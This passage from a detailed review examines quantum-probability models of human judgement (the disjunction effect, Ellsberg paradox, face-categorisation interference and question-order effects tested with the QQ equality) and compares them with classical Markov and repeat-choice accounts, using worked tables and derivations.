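The effect comes from the last row. Someone who ignores the first bet considers only the new one, with its possible loss of $100, whereas someone who averaged the first two rows would accept the new bet. The example uses only ordinary probabilities of one half and violates no law of logic.

The account also predicts that the effect should vanish once people notice that they would accept either way. Tversky and Shafir report that people made aware of their preferences do satisfy the principle. When 87 people saw all three versions on one page, they accepted more often without a known result than with either result. Later data from Broekaert and colleagues are less favourable. Acceptance fell as the stakes grew, whereas the prospect-theory model predicts a rise. They also found raised acceptance in people who had not yet seen any known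 results, so these people had no earlier choices to remind them of their preferences.

*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) describes the same failure to work through each branch of a decision in the prisoner's dilemma. Nobandegani and colleagues offer a more mechanical classical explanation. In their model, a player imagines one possible outcome of cooperating and one of defecting, then picks the better option. Large differences in payoff are more likely to come to mind.

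The player imagines the outcome of each move independently, and so may compare mutual cooperation, which pays 75, with mutual defection, which pays 30. Of the four possible comparisons, only this one favours cooperation. For the game described above, the model predicts a cooperation rate of about 37 per cent, matching the observed rate, if the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the opponent's choice is known, the model predicts almost no cooperation, whereas people cooperated in 3 per cent of games in one case and 16 per cent in the other.

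Nobandegani and colleagues call this behaviour rational, given limited mental resources. That is debatable, because the opponent makes only one choice, and a player who imagined the opponent making the same choice when evaluating both options would always defect. But the model shows that a process governed by classical probability can produce the pattern.

### Learning an outcome and the outcome being true

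Gelastopoulos and Le Mens use their distinction between learning of a win and having won to conclude that neither kind of experiment violates the law of total probability. People who do not know the result accept the second bet equally often whether they have in fact won or lost. If all 98 participants had really played the first bet, the law would require only that 36 per cent be an average of 36 and 36. Among people who do know the result, the overall acceptance rate is an average of 69 and 59. The law holds within each group but does not relate the acceptance rates of one group to those of the other.

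This argument is sound, and some of the quantum researchers partly accept it. Broekaert and colleagues ask readers to take every "violation" in their paper to mean a violation of a prediction derived from the law. Deriving that prediction also requires assuming that an uninformed person behaves like a mixture of people who know they have won and people who know they have lost. But Pothos and Busemeyer's 2022 review still presents the prisoner's-dilemma result as a violation of the law itself.

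A player in the prisoner's dilemma can have an ordinary reason to choose differently when the opponent's choice is unknown. Suppose the player expects the opponent to think alike, and so to make the same choice with probability q. If the player treats their own choice as evidence about the opponent's, cooperating has an expected payoff of 75q + 25(1 − q) and defecting 30q + 85(1 − q). Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff when q exceeds about 0.57. Learning the opponent's choice removes this reason to cooperate, because defecting has the higher payoff whichever choice the opponent made. This reasoning uses only classical probabilities, though critics object that a player's choice can't influence an opponent who decides independently.

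The objection also applies to the quantum model, which represents learning the outcome as a projection onto one part of the uninformed state. If learning the outcome changes how people think about the bet, this link between the informed and uninformed conditions needs as much justification as the Markov model's mixture.

The sure-thing principle is not protected in this way, because it is explicitly about what a person would do with and without knowing the outcome. But group rates can hide violations. Suppose half of a population accepts after a win and after a loss but declines when they don't know the result, and the other half does the opposite. Everyone violates the principle, yet the acceptance rate is 50 per cent in all three conditions. Studies therefore need each person's answers, preferably with repetitions to measure how consistent those answers are.

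Gelastopoulos and Le Mens exempt experiments such as Croson's from their argument because players who guess the opponent's choice receive no new information. Any difference between players who guess and players who do not must then come from giving the guess.

### Economic theories and the Ellsberg paradox

Some economists have used the quantum formalism to revise Savage's theory of rational choice. Their main test case is an urn of the kind described earlier, with 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The second pair of bets is the same as the first except that blue also wins, so by the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers red to green should prefer "red or blue" to "green or blue".

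Pierfrancesco La Mura's projective expected utility, published in 2009, represents a lottery by a vector whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. Its value is the usual expected utility plus cross terms for pairs of outcomes, which act like interference. For a prize worth 1, won with probability p, the value has the form:

value = p + k√(p(1 − p))

Suppose that k is 0.2 and that someone thinks the 200 other balls are either all green or all blue, with equal chances. If this person averages the values for the two possible urns, the bets come out as follows:

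| Bet | If all 200 are green | If all 200 are blue | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Green | 0.76 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Green or blue | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Red or blue | 0.43 | 1 | 0.71 |

The person prefers red to green and "green or blue" to "red or blue", as Ellsberg described. The cross term makes the value curve bend downwards, so an uncertain chance of winning is worth less than a known chance with the same average. Classical theories of ambiguity aversion use curves of this kind without changing the logic of events, so the Ellsberg paradox does not favour the quantum version.

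In 2010, Vladimir Danilov and Ariane Lambert-Mogiliansky replaced Savage's Boolean algebra of events with a more general structure in which the distributive law can fail, and showed which axioms about preferences still lead to expected utility. With Vassili Vergopoulos, they later proved that people whose preferences have this quantum form must revise their beliefs by projective update to stay consistent with their earlier plans when new information arrives.

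This approach does not resolve the Ellsberg paradox by itself. Red, green and blue are exclusive answers to a single question, and for such answers quantum probabilities add as classical ones do. Preferring red to green then implies that red is more probable than green, while preferring "green or blue" to "red or blue" implies that green is more probable than red. To allow both preferences, the theory would have to treat the bets as incompatible questions, although a single draw from the urn determines the outcome of every bet.

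## Decisions made with and without a prior categorisation

When an experimenter tells people the result of a bet, the news can give them an ordinary reason to choose differently. Categorisation studies avoid this problem because participants answer a question themselves before making a decision, and learn whether their answer was right only after they have decided. If answering the question changes their decisions, outside information cannot be the reason.

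### The face task

James Townsend and three colleagues introduced the best-known experiment of this kind in 2000. Participants saw a man's face and decided whether to attack him or withdraw. In some trials they first had to say whether he was a "good guy" or a "bad guy". Attack rates with and without this question differed significantly for 38 of the 138 participants when the face was narrow, and for 34 when it was wide. Chance alone would produce about 7 such cases for each type of face.

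Townsend's group published the test results but not the attack rates, which modellers need. Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky therefore repeated the task with 26 students and 34 photographs for *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making* (2009). The computer made 60 per cent of the narrow faces bad and 60 per cent of the wide faces good. Attacking was the right response to 70 per cent of bad faces and 30 per cent of good ones, so attacking a narrow face was right 54 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). A student's guess about the category added no information to what the face showed, so to earn the most, a student should have attacked every narrow face and withdrawn from every wide one, whether or not they were asked to categorise the face first.

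The students did something else:

| | Narrow faces | Wide faces |
|---|---|---|
| Share called "good" | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Attack rate after "good" | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Attack rate after "bad" | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Attack rate, category first | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Attack rate, decision only | 0.69 | 0.39 |

For narrow faces, students answered "good" and then "attack" in 7 per cent of the category-first trials, and "bad" and then "attack" in 52 per cent, so they attacked in 59 per cent of these trials. They attacked more often, in 69 per cent of trials, when nobody asked for the category. The difference was in this direction for 20 of the 26 students (p = 0.018). The 69 per cent rate is also higher than the attack rates after "good" (41 per cent) and after "bad" (63 per cent), so it cannot be a weighted average of the two. For wide faces, asking for the category made almost no difference.

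### Fitting the angle

The simplest quantum model is a plane in which "good" and "bad" are perpendicular axes and "attack" is an oblique line. A student who has not categorised the face can reach "attack" by two routes, and the interference term depends on the angle θ between their complex amplitudes:

0.69 = 0.07 + 0.52 + 2 × √(0.07 × 0.52) × cos θ

The factor in front of the cosine is 0.38, so cos θ is 0.10 / 0.38, or about 0.26, and θ is about 1.31 radians (75 degrees). Tull and Ozawa give the angle as 1.31π, which must be a slip because it would make the cosine negative and the attack rate 0.38.

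With real amplitudes, the model could predict an attack rate of only 0.97 or 0.21. Complex amplitudes allow every value in between, so matching the observed rate of 0.69 is not evidence for the model.

The Grand Reciprocity equations provide a stricter test, because they imply that:

P(attack given good) + P(attack given bad) = 1

This condition is called double stochasticity. The data for narrow faces nearly satisfy it (0.41 + 0.63 = 1.04), but the data for wide faces do not (0.35 + 0.52 = 0.87). Busemeyer and colleagues reject the two-dimensional model for this reason.

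Interference can produce the small difference for wide faces, 0.39 against 0.37, with a cosine of only about 0.04. Tull and Ozawa, following Busemeyer and Bruza's textbook, report that no angle fits the wide-face data, but one does fit the averages from 2009.

The two-dimensional model also wrongly predicts that the attack rate after a "bad" categorisation will be the same for narrow and wide faces. Each answer in this model is represented by a single dimension, so answering "bad" leaves the participant in the same state whichever kind of face they saw. The observed attack rates were 0.63 for narrow faces and 0.52 for wide ones.

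### Four dimensions and their cost

To repair the model, Busemeyer and colleagues used the four-dimensional one that Pothos and Busemeyer had built for the prisoner's dilemma. It represents "attack" as a plane instead of a line, so the two attack rates no longer have to sum to 1. The interference again arises because belief and intention shift towards agreement. For example, a student who leans towards attacking comes to see the face as bad.

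In the two-dimensional model, which is inconsistent with the data, the distributive law fails for the two answers themselves. In the larger model, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the law fails only when the category before deliberation is combined with the action after it.

The larger model has four adjustable quantities for each kind of face: the probability of "good", two parameters for the payoffs, and the strength of the pull towards agreement, γ. There are also only four averages to fit, so Busemeyer and colleagues fixed one quantity in each case to leave something to test. For wide faces they set γ to zero, which removes the interference and makes the model's attack rate an ordinary weighted average. For narrow faces they fixed a payoff parameter, and the model then gave attack rates of 0.57 with categorisation and 0.74 without, a gap of 0.17 compared with the students' 0.10. They describe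 using three parameters for four data points as "not very impressive at this point", and they had no explanation for why only narrow faces showed the effect.

Under the rival four-state Markov model, every student privately judges the face to be good or bad, and the question only reveals that judgement. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the model can therefore give only a weighted average of the rates after the two answers. It fits the wide faces exactly. For narrow faces it gives 0.59, and it could not reach the observed 0.69 even if the proportions of good and bad in students' private judgements differed from those they reported.

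Adding a fifth state, which students enter only when they are not asked for the category, would let the Markov model fit any result of this experiment. Busemeyer and colleagues set this version aside as too complex. They also concede that their comparison is not quite fair, because the experiment tested the main constraint on the Markov model but not the corresponding constraint on the four-dimensional quantum model.

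### The answer or the prospect of answering

In another set of trials the students decided first and categorised the face afterwards. The categorisation could not have affected a decision already made, so they should have attacked as often as in the decision-only trials. But they attacked only 0.60 of the narrow faces, compared with 0.69 in those trials (p = 0.037).

Busemeyer and colleagues adopt Townsend's suggestion that the students categorised silently before deciding, because people find it natural to categorise first. This may be right, but it would mean that the effect comes from expecting to have to give a category rather than from giving one. It also requires that students did not categorise silently when they only had to decide.

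The order of the trials may also explain the difference. Both of the lower rates come from the first six blocks, while every decision-only trial came in the seventh and last block. Students may have become readier to attack narrow faces by then. But their choices showed no trend over the first six blocks, and practice should also have made them attack fewer wide faces, which it did not. Experimenters could settle this by mixing the trials and, without warning, asking for the category after some decisions.

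### Three larger experiments

Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Interference effects of categorization on decision making*, tested 721 students in three experiments. In the first, they reversed the roles of narrow and wide faces for some students, so that the effect could not depend only on the shape of the face. In the third, they changed how often the appropriate action earned a reward. The table shows the attack rates for faces that were usually bad. The last column is the excess of the decision-only rate over the rate with categorisation first:

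| Experiment (reward rate) | After "good" | After "bad" | Decision only | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (70%) | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Second (70%) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Third (60%) | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Third (80%) | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The effect is real but small, averaging 0.035 over the first two experiments (95 per cent interval 0.018 to 0.053). That average is about a third of the effect's size in 2009. Shorter training may explain the difference, since Robert Nosofsky found an effect of 0.11 when he gave 18 participants six blocks of practice. The effect disappeared when the reward rate was 80 per cent.

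For faces that were usually good, the average effect was close to zero in all three experiments. In the first, however, individual students' deviations, some positive and some negative, were larger than expected by chance, so the question may still have affected some students' decisions.

The new experiments largely fail to reproduce the most striking feature of the 2009 data, a decision-only rate higher than the rate after "bad". Only the first experiment shows it, and by only one point. In the others the decision-only rate lies within the classical bounds, so a Markov model could reproduce it if students classified faces differently when not asked to classify them. It is hard to believe that the difference was as large as the second experiment would require, with students regarding only 4 per cent of the usually bad faces as good when not asked, although they called 24 per cent good when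 asked. The shift is less extreme for the 60 per cent reward rate, where the figures are 12 per cent when not asked and 24 per cent when asked.

Wang and Busemeyer prove that Markov models with any number of states predict no effect, provided that students deliberate the same way on both kinds of trial. The proof therefore does not cover models in which answering changes the deliberation that follows.

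In the second and third experiments, the computer sometimes told students the category before they decided. Even under a Markov model, a difference between these trials and the decision-only trials is unsurprising, because the computer called 40 per cent of the usually bad faces good, far more than the students did. In the second experiment, students attacked 69 per cent of the usually bad faces after the computer told them the face was bad, but 61 per cent after saying so themselves, so they evidently did not treat their own answer as equivalent to the computer's.

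Wang and Busemeyer also consider signal detection theory, in which each face is a point in a space of features and a boundary separates the faces a person attacks from the rest. If categorising a face moved this boundary in a way that reduced attacks, the effect should appear for both kinds of face, and students who showed it strongly for one kind should also show it for the other. The effect appeared for only one kind, and the correlation between the effects for the two kinds was slightly negative. A boundary that moves differently for each kind of face and each kind of trial could still fit the data, but Wang and Busemeyer found no reason for it to move that way.

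Other tasks with the same structure give mixed results. Busemeyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Conte and others with ambiguous figures. People gave a figure its "positive" interpretation in 0.67 of cases when they saw it alone, in 0.60 after judging another figure positive, and in 0.375 after judging another figure negative. The last two rates sum to 0.975, close to the 1 that the two-dimensional model requires, unlike the rates for the wide faces. In a study by Di Nunzio, Bruza and Sitbon, people judged whether news reports were about shipping, some of them after judging whether the same reports were about crude oil. The extra question had opposite effects on ordinary online workers and on those with the platform's "master" status, a difference that no model of the face task predicts.

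### Predicting new data

Wang and Busemeyer gave a Markov model and a quantum model five adjustable parameters each, fitted both to the second experiment, and used the same parameter values to predict the third. The table gives the typical error in the predicted proportions:

| | Second experiment (fitted) | Third experiment (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| Quantum model | 0.061 | 0.058 |

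The Markov model fitted better, but the quantum model predicted slightly better. The two models did about equally well when Wang and Busemeyer fitted them to all the data from the two experiments.

Interference explains little of the quantum model's advantage in prediction. The quantum model's errors were much smaller than the Markov model's at the 60 per cent reward rate and much larger at the 80 per cent rate. The models differ mainly in how strongly rewards affect decisions. At 60 per cent, the Markov model predicted an attack rate of 0.55 for usually bad faces that students had called bad, but the observed rate was 0.66. At 80 per cent, the quantum model predicted 0.68 and the observed rate was 0.75. A Markov model less sensitive to rewards might have predicted better without any interference.

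The quantum model also did not predict which faces would show the effect. Its interference vanishes when the payoff parameters for good and bad faces are equal in size and opposite in sign. Wang and Busemeyer imposed this condition on the usually good faces and required an imbalance for the usually bad ones, so the model had to produce the pattern they had already observed. They suggest that people feel more justified in attacking a usually bad face, which is plausible, but they did not measure this feeling separately.

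### A classical model with second thoughts

Fisher, Houpt and colleagues show in *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models* that ordinary probabilities can also produce the effect. In their model, a person first categorises the face, then either keeps that judgement or reverses it, and finally decides whether to attack. The crucial assumption is that people who have openly called a usually bad face "good" are less likely to reverse their judgement than people who have only thought so.

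In the second experiment, students attacked an average of 0.69 of the usually bad faces when the computer labelled them "bad" and 0.40 when it labelled them "good". When students categorised the faces as bad themselves, they attacked 0.61, which fits the model if they reversed that judgement 28 per cent of the time. They judged 24 per cent of these faces good. If they reversed a silent "good" equally often, but never a spoken one, speaking would lower the overall attack rate by 0.24 × 0.28 × 0.29, or about 0.02. This mechanism, which involves no interference between amplitudes, would produce half the observed effect.

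Fisher and colleagues report that their classical model and the quantum model fit the data about equally well. An effect can be positive, negative or absent for each kind of face, both when students name the category and when the computer does, which makes 81 possible patterns. Both models can produce the same 27. The classical model spreads its predictions more evenly over these patterns, so it is somewhat more flexible, and a good fit is weaker evidence for it. But the quantum model could produce all 81 patterns without the condition that Wang and Busemeyer imposed on the usually good faces.

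The assumption about spoken judgements is also open to criticism. Fisher and colleagues defend it by noting that students attacked slightly less often after their own judgement of "good" than after the computer's (0.37 against 0.40). This is a small difference to base a model on, and they noticed it in the data the model was meant to explain.

In the quantum model, a person has not settled on a category until they answer, whereas in the classical model they have already formed a judgement before being asked, and stating it makes it harder to abandon. Both models allow the question to change the later decision, and attack rates alone do not show which kind of change took place. Tull and Ozawa fit the narrow-face data with three classical states, one for a person who has not yet been asked and one for each answer. Their model does not explain why the attack rates differ, but it shows that the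 rates can be reproduced without superposition.

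## Survey answers given in different orders

In September 1997 Gallup asked half of a sample of 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then the same about Al Gore. The other half heard the two questions in the opposite order. Clinton's rating was 50 per cent when the question about him came first and 57 per cent when it came second. Gore's was 68 per cent when the question about him came first and 60 per cent when it came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

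Such a poll records both answers from every respondent and also reverses the order, which the face task did only in part. It yields two complete tables, one for each order, so a modeller can ask whether the differences between them follow a pattern. The quantum account predicts one before anyone fits a parameter to the data. In *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (2013), Wang and Busemeyer derive this prediction, the QQ equality, and report the joint answers to the poll as proportions. In numbers of people, these are:

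| | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 219 | 243 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 20 | 11 |
| Yes to Gore only | 79 | 86 |
| No to both | 129 | 92 |
| Respondents | 447 | 432 |
| Different answers | 99 (22.1%) | 97 (22.5%) |

The table leaves out people who did not answer yes or no, so its totals differ a little from Gallup's. Between the two question orders, the share answering yes rises from 53 to 59 per cent for Clinton and falls from 76 to 67 per cent for Gore. The order clearly mattered, yet the share of people who answered differently about the two men hardly changed.

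### Four kinds of order effect

David Moore, who reported the poll in 2002, called this pattern a consistency effect, because the two ratings are closer together when each question is asked second than when each is asked first. He attributed it to a general belief that Clinton and Gore were alike. He also described contrast effects, in which the ratings are further apart when the questions are asked second; additive effects, in which both ratings rise; and subtractive effects, in which both fall.

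Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on Moore's example of each type and on two of their own laboratory experiments. The table gives the percentage of people who answered yes to each question when it came first and when it came second, followed by the percentage whose two answers differed. The last column gives the change in that last percentage between the two orders, measured in standard errors. A change of more than 1.96 in either direction counts as significant.

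| Questions A and B | Yes to A | Yes to B | Differ, A first | Differ, B first | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore honest (consistency) | 53 → 59 | 76 → 67 | 22.1 | 22.5 | −0.1 |
| Gingrich, Dole honest (contrast) | 48 → 41 | 69 → 71 | 40.3 | 40.6 | −0.1 |
| Whites dislike blacks, blacks dislike whites (additive) | 42 → 54 | 46 → 56 | 17.9 | 19.8 | −0.7 |
| Rose, Jackson in Hall of Fame (subtractive) | 66 → 54 | 48 → 36 | 34.2 | 19.0 | 5.3 |
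| Racial hostility, laboratory | 31 → 54 | 39 → 54 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 1.2 |
| Affirmative action for minorities, for women, laboratory | 53 → 59 | 70 → 64 | 20.3 | 16.0 | 0.8 |

For the hostility questions, "yes" means that the respondent thought many or almost all members of the group disliked the other group.

Five of the six data sets are consistent with the equality. But the laboratory experiments are weak tests because only about 110 people answered in each order. A deviation of 7.6 percentage points in the first experiment was not statistically significant, though it would have been in a large poll.

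### Proof of the equality

The QQ equality concerns the probability that the answers to A and B differ, one being yes and the other no. It requires this probability to be the same in both orders:

P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

Wang and Busemeyer prove it by showing that the order effects on both questions contain the same inner product. A shorter proof uses Pythagoras. Let P and Q be the projections onto yes to A and yes to B, and suppose A comes first. A person who says yes and then no ends up with the unscaled vector u, and one who says no and then yes ends up with v:

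u = Pψ − QPψ

v = Qψ − QPψ

The squared lengths of u and v are the probabilities of the two ways of differing. Since u lies in "not B" and v lies in B, they are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of u − v. The term QPψ cancels in this subtraction, which leaves:

P(answers differ) = ‖Pψ − Qψ‖²

Swapping A and B reverses the direction of the vector Pψ − Qψ but leaves its length unchanged, so the probability is the same in both orders.

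We can check this with the earlier example with axes at 45 degrees, where Pψ is (0.692, 0.692) and Qψ is (0.837, 0). Their difference is (−0.145, 0.692), whose squared length is 0.50, as the two tables in that example showed.

The proof holds for any dimension of the space and of the subspaces, and it allows for differences between people. If each respondent's probability of answering the two questions differently is the same in both orders, so is the average probability across respondents, provided that the pollster assigns the orders at random. Kang (2026) proves this in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* for any mixture of groups that is the same in both orders. The proof requires that the update be projective and that only the first answer change the respondent's state before the second question.

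Expanding the squared length shows how the model describes similarity:

P(answers differ) = P(A) + P(B) − 2 Pψ·Qψ

Here P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of a yes to each question when it is asked first. Dividing the inner product Pψ·Qψ by the lengths of the two vectors gives what Wang and Busemeyer call a similarity index, which runs from −1 to 1. For Clinton and Gore it is 0.84, which they take as a measure of the similarity Moore had suggested. The size of the index relative to the answer probabilities determines which of Moore's four patterns appears. Because they estimate the index from the same answers that show the order effect, the model can fit all four patterns but does not predict which one a new pair of questions will produce, and only the equality does not depend on such estimates.

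### Why an order effect has to accompany it

A classical Bayesian model satisfies the equality trivially, because it gives each pair of answers the same probability in both orders. A poll with no order effect therefore does not favour the quantum model over one in which people report settled opinions.

Tull and Ozawa describe the equality as a partial absence of an order effect: the individual answers can depend on the order, but the probability that the two answers match does not. In the Clinton poll, asking about Gore first raises "yes to both" by 7.3 percentage points and lowers "no to both" by 7.6, which almost cancel. "Yes to Gore only" rises by 2.2 points and "yes to Clinton only" falls by 1.9. Two tables of four cells can differ in three independent ways, and the equality rules out one of them.

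Classical state-changing models need not obey this restriction. Suppose a respondent would say yes to either question, but question B annoys them so much that they say no to whatever comes next. Their two answers then match only when A comes first. In a Bayesian model with an extra variable for order, the equality would hold only by coincidence.

Wang and Busemeyer conclude that Bayesian and Markov models "generally" fail to predict the equality together with an order effect. This is true of those classes of model as a whole, but some plausible classical process might still satisfy the equality because of features specific to that process.

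### Seventy national surveys

The main test came a year later in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014), which used 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and the two laboratory experiments. The results strongly supported the equality. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, who later used the same data to argue against simpler quantum models, agree that the equality held across the collection.

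Of the 70 surveys they list, 66 come from the Pew Research Center, which ran them between 2001 and 2011, and four come from Gallup. Twenty-six of the Pew surveys pair approval of the president with satisfaction with the state of the country, and another 15 pair approval of the Republican leaders in Congress with approval of the Democratic ones. These 41 surveys therefore repeat two pairs of questions, which makes it less likely that the pattern is due to chance but gives weaker evidence that it extends to other topics. The other 29 surveys cover topics including religious belief, economic policy and abortion.

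The median data set has 741 respondents, or about 370 in each order. At the rates of disagreement typical of these polls, the standard error of the comparison is around three percentage points. A deviation of two or three points could easily go undetected in one such survey, but a consistent pattern of small deviations would be harder to miss across all 70 data sets.

At least seven of the data sets show no significant order effect, so their agreement with the equality does not favour the quantum model. Support for the model comes from the others, particularly those like the Clinton poll, in which individual ratings change far more with question order than the rate of disagreement does.

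A recent review, *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, still calls the equality a falsifiable signature of quantum-like structure and stresses that the model has no free parameter that could be adjusted to fit data that violate it. The equality is falsifiable, but calling it a signature also implies that other kinds of process would not produce it.

### Where the equality fails

The Rose and Jackson poll, which is not among the 72 data sets of 2014, violates the equality by 15 percentage points. Gallup asked whether two baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Because many respondents knew little about the players, the interviewer explained that Rose was ineligible over charges of gambling on baseball games, and Jackson over charges of taking gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. Each explanation came immediately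 before the question about that player.

Wang and Busemeyer say that their model should fail here. After answering about Rose, respondents hear something new about Jackson, so both their first answer and the new information change their state of mind. When Wang and Busemeyer fitted the model to the data anyway, it reproduced the fall in both ratings, but the misfit was still highly significant. Inside Science reports another predicted failure, in surveys that put a third question between the two.

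*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that one could count each explanation as part of its question. The poll would then consist of two long questions in two orders, with nothing between them, and the equality ought to hold. The objection is not decisive, because hearing an explanation and then answering combines two changes, and the result need not be a projection onto a fixed subspace. But it does expose a gap in the theory. Most questions convey some information, if only by reminding people of a name, and the model does not specify how much a question may convey before the equality stops applying. A pollster could test the exemption by reading both explanations to everyone before asking either question. If Wang and Busemeyer are right, the equality should then hold.

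Answers to the unpaid Linda task in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* also violated the equality, and no such explanation is obvious for them. This was one failure among seven tasks, and the students were answering questions about a short fictional story, not about public figures or policies. Still, it shows that the equality does not always hold for successive answers.

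Data that violate the equality count against projective models, whatever the size of their subspaces, but not against every quantum model. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) makes this point, and Kang cites a result by Lebedev and Khrennikov that more general quantum measurements can violate the equality. The equality is therefore a good test of projective update. Someone willing to use other quantum instruments could accept the Linda result and keep a quantum description of the mind, but would lose the prediction that made the surveys impressive.

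### Repeating the first answer

Wang and colleagues challenged others to find a classical explanation. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) responded in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* with a class of repeat-choice models, in which some people answer the second question by repeating their answer to the first. Some of these models predict the equality for all parameter values, and others make it very likely. Kellen and colleagues report that the class accounts for the survey data about as well as the quantum model does.

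Kang's proof for a simple case shows why repetition works. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r, in both orders and after either answer. Otherwise the respondent answers the second question as if it had come first. The two answers can differ only if the respondent does not repeat, so:

P(answers differ) = (1 − r) × [P(A) × P(not B) + P(not A) × P(B)]

Swapping A and B leaves this expression unchanged, and the equality holds exactly. There is an order effect all the same. Some of the people answering B second are giving their answer to A, which pulls the rating for B towards the rating for A:

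P(B when asked second) = P(B) + r × (P(A) − P(B))

This is a consistency effect, and it involves only ordinary probabilities.

The simple case does not fit the Clinton poll. If everyone had the same chances of saying yes, 53 per cent for Clinton and 76 per cent for Gore, r would have to be about 0.54 to bring disagreement down to 22 per cent. When asked about second, Clinton would then rise to 66 per cent and Gore would fall to 64, putting Clinton ahead. The actual changes were much smaller.

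The trouble lies in treating all respondents as alike. Most people who trusted Clinton presumably trusted Gore as well, so their answers would often match without any repetition. Suppose instead that respondents have settled opinions. Of every 100 people, 48 trust both men, 5 trust only Clinton, 28 trust only Gore and 19 trust neither. A third of them, whatever their opinions, repeat their first answer. When Clinton comes first, a third of the 28 who trust only Gore say no twice, and a third of the 5 who trust only Clinton say yes twice. The reverse happens when Gore comes first. In per cent, this gives:

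| | Model, Clinton first | Poll | Model, Gore first | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.7 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 56.3 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Yes to Gore only | 18.7 | 17.7 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| No to both | 28.3 | 28.9 | 20.7 | 21.3 |

Every figure from the model is within 1.3 percentage points of the poll's, a difference that sampling error could easily produce. Disagreement is 22 per cent in both orders. The fit shows that the best-known example of the equality has a classical explanation that pollsters would find natural. It is not evidence that people actually repeated their answers, because the model's four adjustable numbers were chosen to match data with only six independent percentages.

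### The evidence against repetition

The 2014 paper had already considered models of this type. According to Kang, its supplement shows that a repetition model constrained to satisfy the equality predicts order effects proportional to the difference between the two first-place ratings. If 80 per cent say yes to A and 40 per cent to B, the model predicts a large order effect, and if both ratings are 60 per cent, it predicts none. Across the data sets, the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was only 0.04. The supplement also finds that people who anchor on the first answer and adjust from it satisfy the equality only if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

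The near-zero correlation is good evidence against everyone having the same rate of repetition. But Kellen and colleagues argue that when the data are totals for a whole survey, researchers who assume identical respondents can wrongly reject some classical models.

Repeating an earlier answer can produce a contrast effect when some respondents do it more often than others. In one example, half of the respondents repeat their first answer half of the time, and otherwise say yes to A with probability 0.4 and to B with probability 0.6. The other half never repeat, and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. Overall, 60 per cent say yes to A when it is asked first, and 50 per cent say yes to B when it is asked first. When asked second, A rises to 65 per cent and B falls to 45, because repetition affects only the group that says yes to B more often than to A. The gap therefore doubles from 10 to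 20 points, whereas a model with one repetition rate for everyone would predict that it shrinks. The equality still holds because it holds within each half.

If each person is as likely to repeat a yes as a no, any rise in one rating comes with an equal fall in the other, even if people differ from one another. In the poll on racial hostility, both ratings rose, by 12 and 10 percentage points, so this form of repetition cannot fully explain the results. Something else must be involved, such as a greater tendency to repeat a yes than a no.

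Suppose that both questions receive 50 per cent in first place, and that people repeat a yes 40 per cent of the time but never repeat a no just for the sake of repeating it. Each rating then rises to 60 per cent in second place, and the two answers differ for 40 per cent of people in either order. The equality holds here only because the first-place ratings are the same. Kang's general formula for the deviation is:

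deviation = (rate of repeating no − rate of repeating yes) × (P(A) − P(B))

With ratings of 45 and 55 per cent, the deviation would be 4 percentage points, small enough to go undetected in a typical survey. But such a mechanism does not explain why the equality should hold across many surveys whose ratings are further apart. The quantum model has an advantage here because it allows additive and subtractive effects and still requires exact equality.

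Kang mentions simulations from the 2014 supplement in which processes of partial revision deviate from the equality by less than 1.5 percentage points. This complicates the comparison, because a deviation that small would be hard to distinguish from zero even in the largest survey in the collection.

Better data would help more than further models of the same aggregated answers. Kellen and colleagues recommend moving away from aggregated data. A researcher could do this by asking each person many pairs of questions and estimating how readily that person repeats an answer. The repetition account predicts that frequent repeaters will show larger shifts toward their own first answers. It would be hard to defend if people with no tendency to repeat answers still showed order effects that obeyed the equality.

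Kang also tried the test on a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Its answers were almost deterministic for 17 of the 18 question pairs, so the test could not show which kind of process had produced them.

### A stricter test of one-dimensional answers

The equality leaves open how large the subspaces for yes and no are. If each answer is one-dimensional, reciprocity adds the Grand Reciprocity equations, which require four conditional probabilities to be equal. In the Clinton poll they are far apart:

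| Conditional probability | Poll |
|---|---|
| Yes to Gore, after yes to Clinton | 0.92 |
| Yes to Clinton, after yes to Gore | 0.74 |
| No to Gore, after no to Clinton | 0.62 |
| No to Clinton, after no to Gore | 0.89 |

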